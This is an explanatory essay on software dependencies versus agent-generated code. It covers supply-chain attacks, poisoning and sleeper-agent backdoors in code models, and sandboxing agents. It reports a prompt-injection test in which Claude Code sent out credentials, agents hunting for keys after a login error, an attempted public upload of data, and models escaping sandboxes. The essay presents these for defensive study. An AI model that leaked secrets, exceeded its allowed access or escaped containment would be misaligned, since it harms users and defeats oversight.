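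This influence can be deliberate. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues added a small number of specially written files to the training data of code-completion models. This made the models more likely to suggest insecure options, such as a weak encryption mode, and the researchers could limit the effect to chosen projects or developers. The models were far smaller and simpler than current coding agents.

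Poisoning a larger model does not seem to require proportionally more malicious documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden response at every size, although the larger models had trained on much more clean text. The models produced harmless gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that the effect would survive the further training that commercial models receive.

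Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied that last problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated another. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Because the researchers controlled the training, the result applies most directly to a dishonest developer or an intruder at the company, and less directly to an outsider who can only publish web pages.

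A trigger may also appear without any attacker. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the task. The rate rose from 19% to as much as 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that this was an accidental effect of training.

Together, these studies make it plausible that an outsider could poison a commercial model so that it writes insecure utilities, though none shows this happening to a current one. The work on triggers suggests that ordinary testing could miss such an attack, because the model would write secure code whenever the trigger was absent.

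Prompt injection gives an attacker an easier route. Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, warned of this risk after the LiteLLM attack, although he favours lean custom code over long chains of dependencies. ChainDrop wrote itself into the configuration files of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on the machine. An attacker with that access could also change the instructions an agent follows when it writes code. Even without an attacker, an agent can copy flaws from nearby code.

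The agent's own software also adds risk. A developer might ask an agent to write a function to avoid installing a package, while the framework that runs the agent has installed LiteLLM. In its first account of the October attack, LiteLLM said that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM then stored in its logs, where the attackers could have found it.

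### How far the reply holds

Supporters can reply that a team using a coding agent already trusts the model, and that generated code is short enough to read, unlike a large dependency tree.

The point about existing trust is mostly right. If a model can already edit the project and run commands, having it write twenty more lines gives an attacker little more to gain. Keeping the package doesn't avoid AI-written code either, because maintainers now receive so much of it. Novati mentions that Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, banned AI-generated contributions to it.

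But trusting a model to connect existing parts is different from trusting it to write the parts that enforce security. A poisoned or error-prone model would have to misuse or bypass a well-tested extractor to leave files exposed, but if it writes the extractor itself, it only has to omit one check. Relying on a single supplier also concentrates the risk, because a hidden trigger in a popular model could put similar flaws into thousands of projects, with no advisory to warn their maintainers.

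The argument that people can read generated code is strongest against deliberate tampering. In March, the LiteLLM code that PyPI delivered differed from the source that developers could read on GitHub. With committed code, reviewers read the same file that runs, and nobody can replace it later by taking over a stranger's account. Novati thinks a person could audit a few hundred lines in an afternoon, whereas hardly anyone reads hundreds of packages and all their updates.

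Reading the code is less helpful for finding accidental flaws, or deliberate ones that look accidental. Malware that collects passwords and sends them to an unknown address stands out in a short file, but a reviewer will notice a missing check only if they know it should be there. Novati says the best argument against his own position is that a team's private code may have vulnerabilities that nobody else will find, because nobody else uses it.

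Generating a small utility is a reasonable choice when someone reviews the code. A team that commits a ten-line identifier function, for example, can check every line. This argument doesn't cover one-off code, which usually runs unread.

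## The case for maintained dependencies

Defenders of maintained packages base their case on flaws discovered after code has been reviewed. A team that reviews a generated utility may catch every flaw its reviewers know to look for, but someone may later discover a kind of flaw that none of them had in mind. The team then needs a way to hear about it and fix it. A maintained package has users who report problems and maintainers who fix them, and each fix is available to everyone who updates.

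### What a package collects over the years

An HTTP client is the part of a program that sends requests to web servers. One user might find that it fails behind an unusual company proxy, another that it mixes up replies when many requests run at once, and a third that a certain combination of headers breaks on older servers. The maintainers fix each problem, and the fixes stay in later versions. Nobody wrote these requirements down in advance, so a developer asking an agent for a new client wouldn't know to put them in the prompt.

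A model trained on the library's source may reproduce some of the fixes, but the developer can't easily tell which ones are missing. Novati's team had this problem when it found bugs in its own code that had long been fixed in the packages it replaced.

One proposal would replace packages with a "prompt registry", where library authors would publish prompts and each developer's agent would generate the code from them. For an HTTP client, the prompt would need tests for every platform, and someone would have to rerun them whenever a model changed. Improved prompts would need version numbers, and teams would need a lockfile to keep everyone on the same versions. The registry would then have most of the features of a package manager, but code that agents had already generated wouldn't receive fixes.

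This argument is weaker for very small packages, because replacing one with generated code discards little maintenance history. In 2019, 30% of the 750,000 packages on npm depended, directly or indirectly, on escape-string-regexp, a single function of about eight lines that may never need to change again.

### Reuse with inspection

Ian Miell, an engineer who works on compliance, presented the case for generated code to an experienced chief information security officer. In *Reinventing The Wheel, Now At A Bargain Price!*, he describes a friend in the defence industry who needed a small part of a large open-source library. Adding the library would have meant justifying it, mapping its dependencies and doing more paperwork whenever someone found a flaw in it. The friend had a model write the part he needed instead.

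The officer strongly rejected the idea. Miell accepts much of the objection, because companies have learned that private code often goes without review, tests or documentation. "'We wrote it ourselves' is not a security argument," he writes. He replies that models can now do much of the security checking cheaply, and that libraries carry their own risks. He would still use a library for cryptography or time zones, and he favours one wherever the work is hard to get right and a mature, well-supported library exists.

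The savings made by Miell's friend are weaker evidence than they seem. The friend's employer scrutinises libraries more closely than its own code, so generating the function avoided the scrutiny without necessarily reducing the risk. Miell also counts it as a benefit that private code adds nothing to the list of components a team has to monitor. This spares the team irrelevant alerts, but it also means the team gets no alerts about real flaws in that code.

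Developers can rely on packages without trusting them blindly. Russ Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, describes adding a package as handing the work of writing, testing and maintaining code to a stranger on the internet. Cox, who worked on dependency management for the Go language, recommends reading some of the code, running its tests, and checking how quickly the maintainers fix bugs and what vulnerabilities the package has had. Ideally, a developer would do the same for every transitive dependency. Cox admits that he has done only some of these checks, for some of his own dependencies.

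Inspection can also lead a team to write its own code. When Cox and a colleague began work on a search engine for source code at Google in 2006, the obvious choice for matching text patterns was PCRE, a popular library. Google's security team knew that PCRE had a history of memory errors, especially in the part that reads the patterns. The plan changed from isolating that part to replacing it, and eventually to replacing the whole library. Google then published the result as RE2, an open-source package with its own name and version numbers, which an agent's private utility would lack.

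### How a fix reaches every user

Suppose a researcher finds that an invented HTTP package called webfetch doesn't check security certificates properly. The repair then goes through five steps.

1. The researcher privately tells the maintainers, who commonly get 90 days to release a fix before the details become public.
2. The maintainers correct the code and release version 2.3.1.
3. An advisory names the package, the affected versions (2.0.0 to 2.3.0) and the fixed version. It usually includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
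4. A scanner compares the advisory with each project's component list. The formal version of this list, a *software bill of materials* or SBOM, records every package in a program and its version, including transitive dependencies. A lockfile can serve the same purpose. If the list includes webfetch 2.2.4, the scanner raises an alert.
5. A developer, or a tool such as Dependabot, proposes the update. The project runs its tests, releases a new version of its own software and replaces the copies running on its servers.

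The fourth step takes little work because the scanner only compares names and version numbers. Because it doesn't analyse the flaw, it may raise an alert about a function that the project never uses.

The chain can break at any step. On 7 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, released a fix for a serious vulnerability. The credit agency Equifax received a government warning the next day. Cox recounts that Equifax ran scans on 9 and 15 March, but neither found a group of public-facing servers that used Struts. Attackers found them on 13 May and stole information about 148 million people. The fix and the warning were prompt, but Equifax didn't have a complete record of where it ran Struts.

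The early steps are often slow. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software vendors. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It stayed in that range in 2026 even though new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Many projects then wait before installing the fix.

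### The same flaw in a generated copy

Suppose that agents in a thousand projects write their own HTTP clients, and a hundred of these have the same flaw in how they check certificates. When a program connects to a site securely, the site presents a certificate signed by an authority that the program trusts. The client should check both the signature and whether the certificate belongs to the site it meant to reach. If it skips the second check, an attacker who can intercept the connection can present a valid certificate for a different site and read everything the program sends. Ordinary tests won't reveal the mistake, because genuine sites present the right certificates.

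Six months later, a researcher notices the flaw in one of the hundred projects and tells its developers. If that project is a published product, an advisory can warn its users, but the other 99 teams hear nothing. Their generated clients have no common name for an advisory to use and no version numbers to separate faulty copies from repaired ones. They also don't appear in any component list, so a scanner that matches names won't find them. Regenerating the client won't help much either, because the model may have changed and would probably write different code anyway.

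A different kind of scanner searches the code itself for dangerous patterns. Someone could write a rule for the certificate mistake, and every team that ran it might find its own copy of the mistake. This is the best substitute for an advisory, but each team has to run the scanner, and the rule has to match the many ways a model might write the same mistake.

The example also overstates the danger in the most common case. An agent writing in Python or JavaScript would normally build its client on the language's own HTTPS functions, which check certificates by default. The language's maintainers fix those functions and publish advisories about them. Generated code that relies mostly on the standard library therefore still benefits from shared fixes, except in the parts the agent writes itself.

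One-off code needs no repair, although the agent may make the same mistake in its next script.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 3,238 commits in projects that use Copilot, Claude, Devin or Cursor. Files written by agents received significantly less maintenance than files written by people, and people did about 83% of the maintenance on agents' files. Less maintenance could mean that the files had fewer problems or that nobody was looking for them, and a count of commits can't show which.

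### Is unique code a smaller target?

Supporters of generated code can reply that a flaw in a private function is less useful to attackers because it works against only one team, while a flaw in a popular package works against thousands of projects. Miell considers this kind of obscurity useful but obviously not sufficient.

A rough calculation helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose *N* projects need the same function. If they share a package that turns out to have a flaw, all *N* are exposed until they update, which takes *T*ₚ days on average. If they generate their own copies and a fraction *f* of the copies has the flaw, *fN* projects are exposed for *T*₉ days each. Let *a*ₚ and *a*₉ be the average number of attacks per day on each exposed project. The generated copies suffer fewer attacks only if

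*f* × *T*₉ × *a*₉ < *T*ₚ × *a*ₚ

If projects update the package after 30 days, 10% of the generated copies have the flaw, and these copies keep it for 600 days, then the left side is 60*a*₉ and the right side is 30*a*ₚ. The generated copies are then safer only if attackers target them less than half as often as the package. These numbers are invented, but they show that obscurity has to make up for slow repair. Obscurity is less able to do so if models often repeat the same mistakes, which raises *f*, or if AI makes private code easy to search, which raises *a*₉.

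Models repeat their mistakes. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications. They ran two code scanners on a set of each model's applications and matched the findings to features any visitor could see, such as a login form or a checkout page. From this they built a table for each model, listing the flaws that tended to come with each feature. For Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, logins tended to come with insecure random numbers.

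Kordonsky and colleagues then used the tables to predict flaws in new applications from their visible features alone. At least one prediction matched one scanner's findings in 69.4% of applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. For the other scanner, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. The tables also worked on kinds of application that weren't used to make them, which suggests that the flaws came more from how the models write code than from the task. About 20 sample applications were enough to make a useful table.

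An attacker could therefore prepare by having a popular model write a few applications and studying its mistakes. The attacker would need to know which model the target had used, but even a table for the wrong model kept about three-quarters of its coverage in a test with one of the scanners. The experiment did not include actual attacks. A scanner finding is not always exploitable, and when Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's pointed to code that was actually insecure. They also studied whole web applications, which have more visible features than a small utility.

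Other evidence suggests that several models make some of the same mistakes. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received identical requests for small automation programs, and all but three of the vulnerabilities appeared in code from more than one model. Path traversal, the flaw that lets an archive extractor write outside its folder, appeared in several kinds of program.

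Copies still differ somewhat. Running several independently written versions of a program and comparing their results can make software more reliable, and this works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three AI-written versions delivered only 43% of the improvement that fully independent ones would have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI assistants make programmers' style and implementation more alike, while their overall approaches to a problem stay varied. This variety doesn't help much if the flaw is a missing check, because two extractors with quite different designs can both fail to check file paths.

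AI also makes it cheaper to search code that no human expert would have bothered to examine. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November 2026 agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help, and their reports were about as accurate as an expert's. This was true even of models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was correct in 94.5% of its reports on a production codebase. Lbath and colleagues also list a September 2026 report by Gambit Security about AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops at $25 a target. At that price, an attacker can afford to attack a business that uses code nobody else has.

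Owners of private code can use the same tools and give them the full source. So far, owners seem to have gained the most. In 2026, vendors' CVE records about their own software rose 2.8 times, while records from outside researchers and similar sources rose 1.6 times. A team that regularly scans its generated code could shorten *T*₉ considerably.

The median time between a flaw's CVE record and its listing as exploited has stayed at two to five days since 2022, so public records don't yet show attackers moving faster. But this measure covers only flaws with CVE numbers, and an attack on one company's generated code would usually not appear in it, so it can't show whether obscurity still protects such code.

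### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of millions of websites, fixed two flaws known as PHP2Shell. IT Masters Mag's *Parches para PHP2Shell* credits researchers at Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with the discovery, and traces both flaws to PHP's potential to leave its memory corrupted when a request ended abnormally. An attacker could exploit this to run code on the server without logging in.

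Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws affected every PHP installation that served web requests. In the most exposed setup, the attack worked before any of the site's own code ran, so even a careful developer could not stop it in that code.

The flaws had been in PHP for decades. Wiz said that exploiting them took a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models had made it much easier. This weakens the idea that many users will eventually find every serious bug. But once the tools had improved, several parties searched PHP for flaws at the same time, and Lbath and colleagues note that three reported the same one within six weeks.

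PHP released its fixes on 21 October. According to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, Linux distributors had received the patches in advance so they could prepare their own packages. Security agencies told organisations that couldn't update to consider taking their systems offline. A single announcement gave administrators everywhere the flaws' CVE numbers and the versions to install. The announcement came too late for some, since Amazon's cloud division had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

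The release didn't cover every version, as this summary of Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* shows.

| PHP version | What the PHP project provided |
|---|---|
| 8.2 to 8.5 | A new release with the fixes |
| 7.4 to 8.1 | Source code patches, for users who build PHP themselves |
| 5.4 to 7.3 | Nothing |

Some Linux vendors offer fixes for older versions of PHP, but they may not change the version number, which can make scanner results unreliable. Administrators also had to restart PHP after updating it and check the copy serving the site, which could differ from the one found by checking the version on the command line. Hal Pomeranz, a forensics expert quoted by Help Net Security, expects that many forgotten and embedded installations will never receive the fix.

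Less than a month later, PHP's users had to update again. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* reports that a new flaw, phpAfterShell, got around the October fix. An attacker could interrupt PHP while it was writing a session file, which stores information about a visitor, and leave behind data that PHP would later load as objects of the attacker's choosing. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* counts 18 numbered vulnerabilities among the fixes in PHP 8.5.13, the newest of the four releases. Root.cz knew of no attacks using the new flaws at the time. Maintainers can get a repair wrong, but they can also send the correction to the same users through another update.

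Both sides can cite this episode, because one piece of shared code exposed a large part of the web and one team repaired it for everyone on a supported version. But it is a poor guide to small utilities, since nobody proposes that each site generate its own programming language. A site that had replaced all its packages with generated PHP would still have needed both updates.

### When maintainers run short of time

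All of this assumes that someone maintains the package. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI agents could reduce the number of maintainers. They define "vibe coding" as building software through an agent that chooses and combines packages, often without the user knowing which ones. In their economic model, AI has two opposing effects. It makes software cheaper to build, which encourages people to create more packages, but it also keeps users away from the documentation, discussions and websites through which many maintainers find paying customers, earn a reputation or learn of job offers.

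In the model, a developer pays to create a package before knowing how good it will be. The developer publishes it only if the expected reward covers the fixed cost of sharing it, which includes maintenance. The reward is proportional to the number of people who use the package directly. If a share *v* of users work through an agent, the reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) times its earlier level.

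The table shows the long-run results if 70% of users work through agents. The first two figures are from Koren and colleagues, and the others follow from their formulas with their preferred values.

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Maintainers' reward per user | −70% |
| Cost of developing software, from AI's direct effect | −12% |
| Number of published packages | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | −5% |
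| Overall benefit to users | −36% |

The reward could fall by only about 11% before fewer developers created packages. One way to stay within that limit would be for each agent user to bring maintainers at least 84% of what a direct user does. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages.

The size of the decline depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers earn only from direct users. Many important projects are supported by company employees or foundation grants, but the model's main case leaves out such income. The model also assumes that packages differ only in quality, and its estimate of how easily users switch between them comes from research on video games. It defines "quality" as usefulness, so the small fall in the table is weak evidence of how fast maintainers will repair vulnerabilities.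 The model also assumes that agents always use packages. If they generated replacements instead, maintainers would lose users as well as visitors.

Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, provides evidence for the basic mechanism. According to its creator, downloads kept rising while visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and revenue fell by close to 80%. Matt Farina of the software company SUSE, quoted in TechTarget's *Vibe coding is killing open source, increasing software risk*, points out that fewer questions and bug reports can be a relief to maintainers. But packages improve because users report problems, so a drop in genuine reports would slowly weaken the main argument for using packages.

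The predicted collapse in new packages has not happened. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that growth in new packages on PyPI slowed from about 26% a year before December 2022 to about 12% a year afterwards, following a one-time drop. Crates.io, the Rust registry, had a similar drop but no clear slowdown. Comparing growth before and after that date doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and a count of new packages doesn't show whether anyone maintains the existing ones.

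Maintainers' workload is a more immediate problem. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) studied 294 widely used projects and found that after 2025 they received more proposed changes but accepted a smaller share of them and completed fewer of their open issues. Security reports are also accumulating. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed the issues in 165 (5%) of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly. Some of those reports were probably recent, and the maintainers may have judged others unimportant. Google's Big Sleep project sends maintainers a small number of selected reports, and 94% of those had been fixed.

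Applying fixes, the last step of the repair chain, is also neglected. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. It found that 83% were concerned about the work created by large numbers of updates, and only 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something, followed by lack of time. Among teams with someone in a dedicated role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. Abby Kearns, who wrote the post, runs ActiveState, which helped pay for the survey and sells vetted open-source packages.

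In the same survey, 60% of respondents said AI tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their code. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency. Both can be true, since a project that accepts hundreds of agents' pull requests a year will still gain several packages, each with its own updates.

Figures on abandoned packages are easy to misread. TechTarget reports that 93% of the applications examined by the security company Black Duck contained a component with no development in the previous two years. The average application had more than 1,100 components. If dormant components were spread at random, only 0.24% of components would have to be dormant for 93% of applications that size to contain at least one. Some packages, such as escape-string-regexp, are dormant because they are finished. More worryingly, the software company Sonatype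 found in 2023 that nearly 20% of the Java and JavaScript projects with active maintainers a year earlier no longer had any.

An overworked maintainer may also accept help from an attacker. In early 2024, researchers found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had spent two years winning the trust of the project's only maintainer.

An abandoned package can leave its users worse off than a generated copy would. If someone publishes an advisory about a flaw in the package, attackers learn where the flaw is, but no new version fixes it. Users of PHP 7.3 and earlier were in this position in October unless a supplier offered them a patch.

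## The case for confining both kinds of code

Packages and generated code can both be malicious or contain flaws that nobody fixes. A third group of engineers therefore assumes that an agent will eventually run bad code, and tries to limit the harm that code can do. They follow *least privilege*, the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. NVIDIA tells developers to treat model-written code as untrusted and run it in a sandbox, because filtering alone misses too much. These engineers would treat downloaded packages the same way.

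The argument is strongest for credentials. An agent can expose the kind of secrets that the LiteLLM malware stole, even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other keys it could use. If it had written a script to do this and published the log, the result could have been as bad as the malware. In both cases the code has to be able to read the secrets and send them somewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task.

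In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, it included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, so they did little to help when the user had supplied the request. A rule that hid the credentials file or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft even if nobody spotted the trick.

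One-off code needs this protection most, because the only check before it runs is often a prompt asking the user to approve a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

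The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier. But even the classifier let through about one dangerous command in nine. A sandbox can limit what a command can do without first detecting that it is dangerous.

### From fixed tools to programs

Early agents mostly called tools one at a time. To find the weather in Austin, a model wrote a structured message naming a weather tool and the city. The surrounding software ran the tool and returned the result, and the model then chose its next step. Comparing ten cities could take ten calls.

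In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models write Python programs instead, an approach they called CodeAct. A program could call a tool in a loop, keep results for later and use any installed package. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code matched or beat the other formats for 12 of 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the next best format. With code it also needed fewer rounds, averaging 5.5 rather than 7.7. Most of the open-source models of the time were too weak to benefit much.

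The idea spread to commercial products in 2025. In September, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* described a version from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's software turns the tools on MCP servers into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Varda and Pai think this works well because models have trained on huge amounts of real code but few examples of tool calls.

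Anthropic's *Code Execution with MCP*, which followed in November, describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales record. With separate tool calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for a two-hour meeting. A program can instead pass the transcript directly from one function to the other. This also keeps any malicious instructions in the transcript away from the model, unless the program prints them.

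By March 2026, *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) listed the technique as the default on all Cloudflare portals, which give agents access to a company's MCP servers. Anthropic now lets Claude write Python that calls a developer's tools from a sandboxed container. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that agents are moving towards throwaway scripts.

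Cost and speed drove much of this change. In one of Anthropic's examples, letting the agent load only the tool definitions it needed cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The company acknowledges that generated programs need a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not need.

### Command lists and interpreters

An agent using a fixed tool can only set the tool's parameters. If a weather tool accepts only a city name, the agent can ask about the wrong city, but it can't use the tool to delete a file. An *interpreter*, the software that runs programs in a language such as Python, accepts any program, so the agent can do whatever its environment permits.

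The same principle applies to an allow-list of commands. A list that permits only a text search and a code formatter restricts the agent considerably. Adding a general interpreter lets the agent do anything a program in that language could do. Some routine development commands are nearly as broad. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that running a project's tests or installing a package can amount to running arbitrary code if an attacker has influenced the contents.

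Many developers have rules this broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". Nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of users with rules. Auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most approval prompts, ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

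Lists of forbidden commands have a related problem, because whoever writes one has to anticipate every harmful command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of weakness.

Cloudflare's design gives generated programs some of the limits of fixed tools. A generated program can perform any calculation, but it has no internet access and can act on the outside world only through the functions it is given. It has no access to the keys for the services behind those functions, because a supervising program outside the sandbox receives each call, adds the key and forwards the request. Varda and Pai say the AI therefore "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This is true of those keys as long as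 the isolation holds and no function returns one.

The program can still misuse its functions. If one of them deletes customer records, a faulty loop could delete thousands of them without access to a key. The functions therefore need narrow permissions, just as fixed tools do.

### How the layers work together

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the file and network rules in Claude Code. By default, a command in the sandbox can write only inside the project folder but can read almost the entire computer, so users have to block access to folders that contain keys. Network requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved domains. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and every program it starts. A package's install script therefore runs under the same limits as a Python file the agent just wrote.

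NVIDIA explains that the operating system should enforce the confinement because the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but can't see or control the programs that the command launches.

File and network rules depend on each other. If the network is open, malicious code can send out every file it can read. If the code can write anywhere, it may be able to change a system file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. NVIDIA also recommends stopping the agent from changing its own configuration files, even those inside the project, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

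Some tasks need credentials. A script that reads a sales database, for example, could use a token that gives read-only access to one table and expires after ten minutes. Someone who steals the token gets far less access than the developer's permanent password would give. A separate process can add protection by holding the token and making requests for the script, as in Cloudflare's design.

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found that network rules slowed its work and made its attacks less reliable. But when agents could read their own keys, the testers could sometimes get them to reveal the keys in a chat reply. Blocking the network didn't stop this, because the agent must still be able to reply to its user. The red team concluded that permanent secrets should stay out of the agent's environment.

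The last layer separates the sandbox from the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes share the computer's *kernel*, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives stronger separation, but it takes longer to start. NVIDIA says this delay is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Cloudflare uses *isolates*, lightweight JavaScript environments that start in a few milliseconds. It can create one for each script and discard it afterwards, so files and keys don't build up.

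Sandboxes take work to maintain, since someone has to configure access for each new task that needs it. They can also save work by reducing permission prompts, which fell by 84% with Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic.

### A data-cleaning script

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean a spreadsheet of 10,000 customer records. The agent writes a script that standardizes the dates, merges duplicates and saves a new file. In one version, the script imports a package that contains a credential thief. In another, it imports only the standard library, but the agent has added a step that uploads the program's settings and the rows that caused the error to a public website if anything fails.

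The second version resembles a real incident at Anthropic. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the company's classifier blocked it.

The table shows what could happen in either version.

| Environment | Credentials | Customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Open network, credentials available | The script can send them out | The script can send it out |
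| Open network, no credentials | There are none to steal | The script can send it out |
| No network, credentials available | The script can't send them, but may put them in its output | The script can't send it |
| No network, no credentials | There are none to steal | The script can't send it |

Cleaning a spreadsheet doesn't require a network connection or credentials, so the last row is the obvious choice. If the script needs a package, someone can install it beforehand in a separate sandbox that also contains no secrets. The agent should also get read-only access to the original spreadsheet, so that a faulty script can't destroy the only copy.

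None of these precautions ensures that the cleaned data is correct. If the company writes 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026 and the script reads this as 4 March, the new file will contain the wrong date. The sandbox won't stop this, because the script is supposed to write that file. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxes explicitly leaves inaccurate output to the user.

### When agents keep their tools

One-off code is temporary only if the agent discards it. Anthropic suggests that agents build up a collection of working functions for future tasks. A saved function then acts like an unvetted dependency. An agent can run it in a later session without checking the code, perhaps with more sensitive data or broader access than the original task had.

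In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents reuse such tools. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, with each pair based on a different type of vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first had to extract an ordinary archive and could save a tool for doing so. It then had to extract a second archive, which might contain a file name that led outside the destination folder. Another model judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

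On average, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction reflects the worst model, not the average. Slightly more than half of the failures came from flaws in the saved tools. In the rest, the tool was secure but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

These figures don't show how often saved tools are unsafe in everyday work, because Shao and colleagues chose tasks that would expose known weaknesses. Each model faced only 25 cases, so one case changed its score by four percentage points. The models are also more than a year old. The main results don't compare saved tools with code written fresh for each task, so they can't show whether saving a tool made agents less safe.

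A tool can also become unsuitable when the task changes. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients. A sandbox could stop the tool from sending the records anywhere, but it wouldn't remove the ages and postcodes.

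Agents were even worse at judging outside code. Shao and colleagues added malicious code to popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples, though it refused 69.0% when told to assess safety first. These results support confining both kinds of code, since the agents often failed to recognise problems in their own tools or in other people's.

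Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent saves it, then having a model check it again before each reuse in a new context. They didn't test this. A team could also delete generated scripts by default and require approval before an agent keeps one.

### Where confinement falls short

Confinement is much less useful for committed code with accidental flaws. An agent might write and test an archive extractor in a secure sandbox without causing any harm, even if the extractor doesn't check file paths. That flaw becomes dangerous when the company runs the extractor on a server that accepts uploads from strangers. The server can have a sandbox too, but the extractor still needs access to customers' files, and an attacker who exploits the flaw may get the same access.

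Even during development, an agent usually needs permission to change the project. Anthropic warns that a sandbox that grants this permission can't protect the project's code from unwanted changes. If a hijacked agent inserts a flaw and nobody notices it in review, the flaw can leave the sandbox with the next release.

A sandbox protects only against code that runs inside it. Agent software often starts plugins and local MCP servers outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its built-in file tools, which have their own permission system. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting to prevent this.

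Isolation software can also contain flaws. Rashidi confirmed four patched vulnerabilities in software that agents use or run on, including two in Claude Code and one in runc, a program that runs many containers. At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Rashidi found almost no research that compares isolation with access controls on the same tests, so there is little evidence about which gives more protection for the effort.

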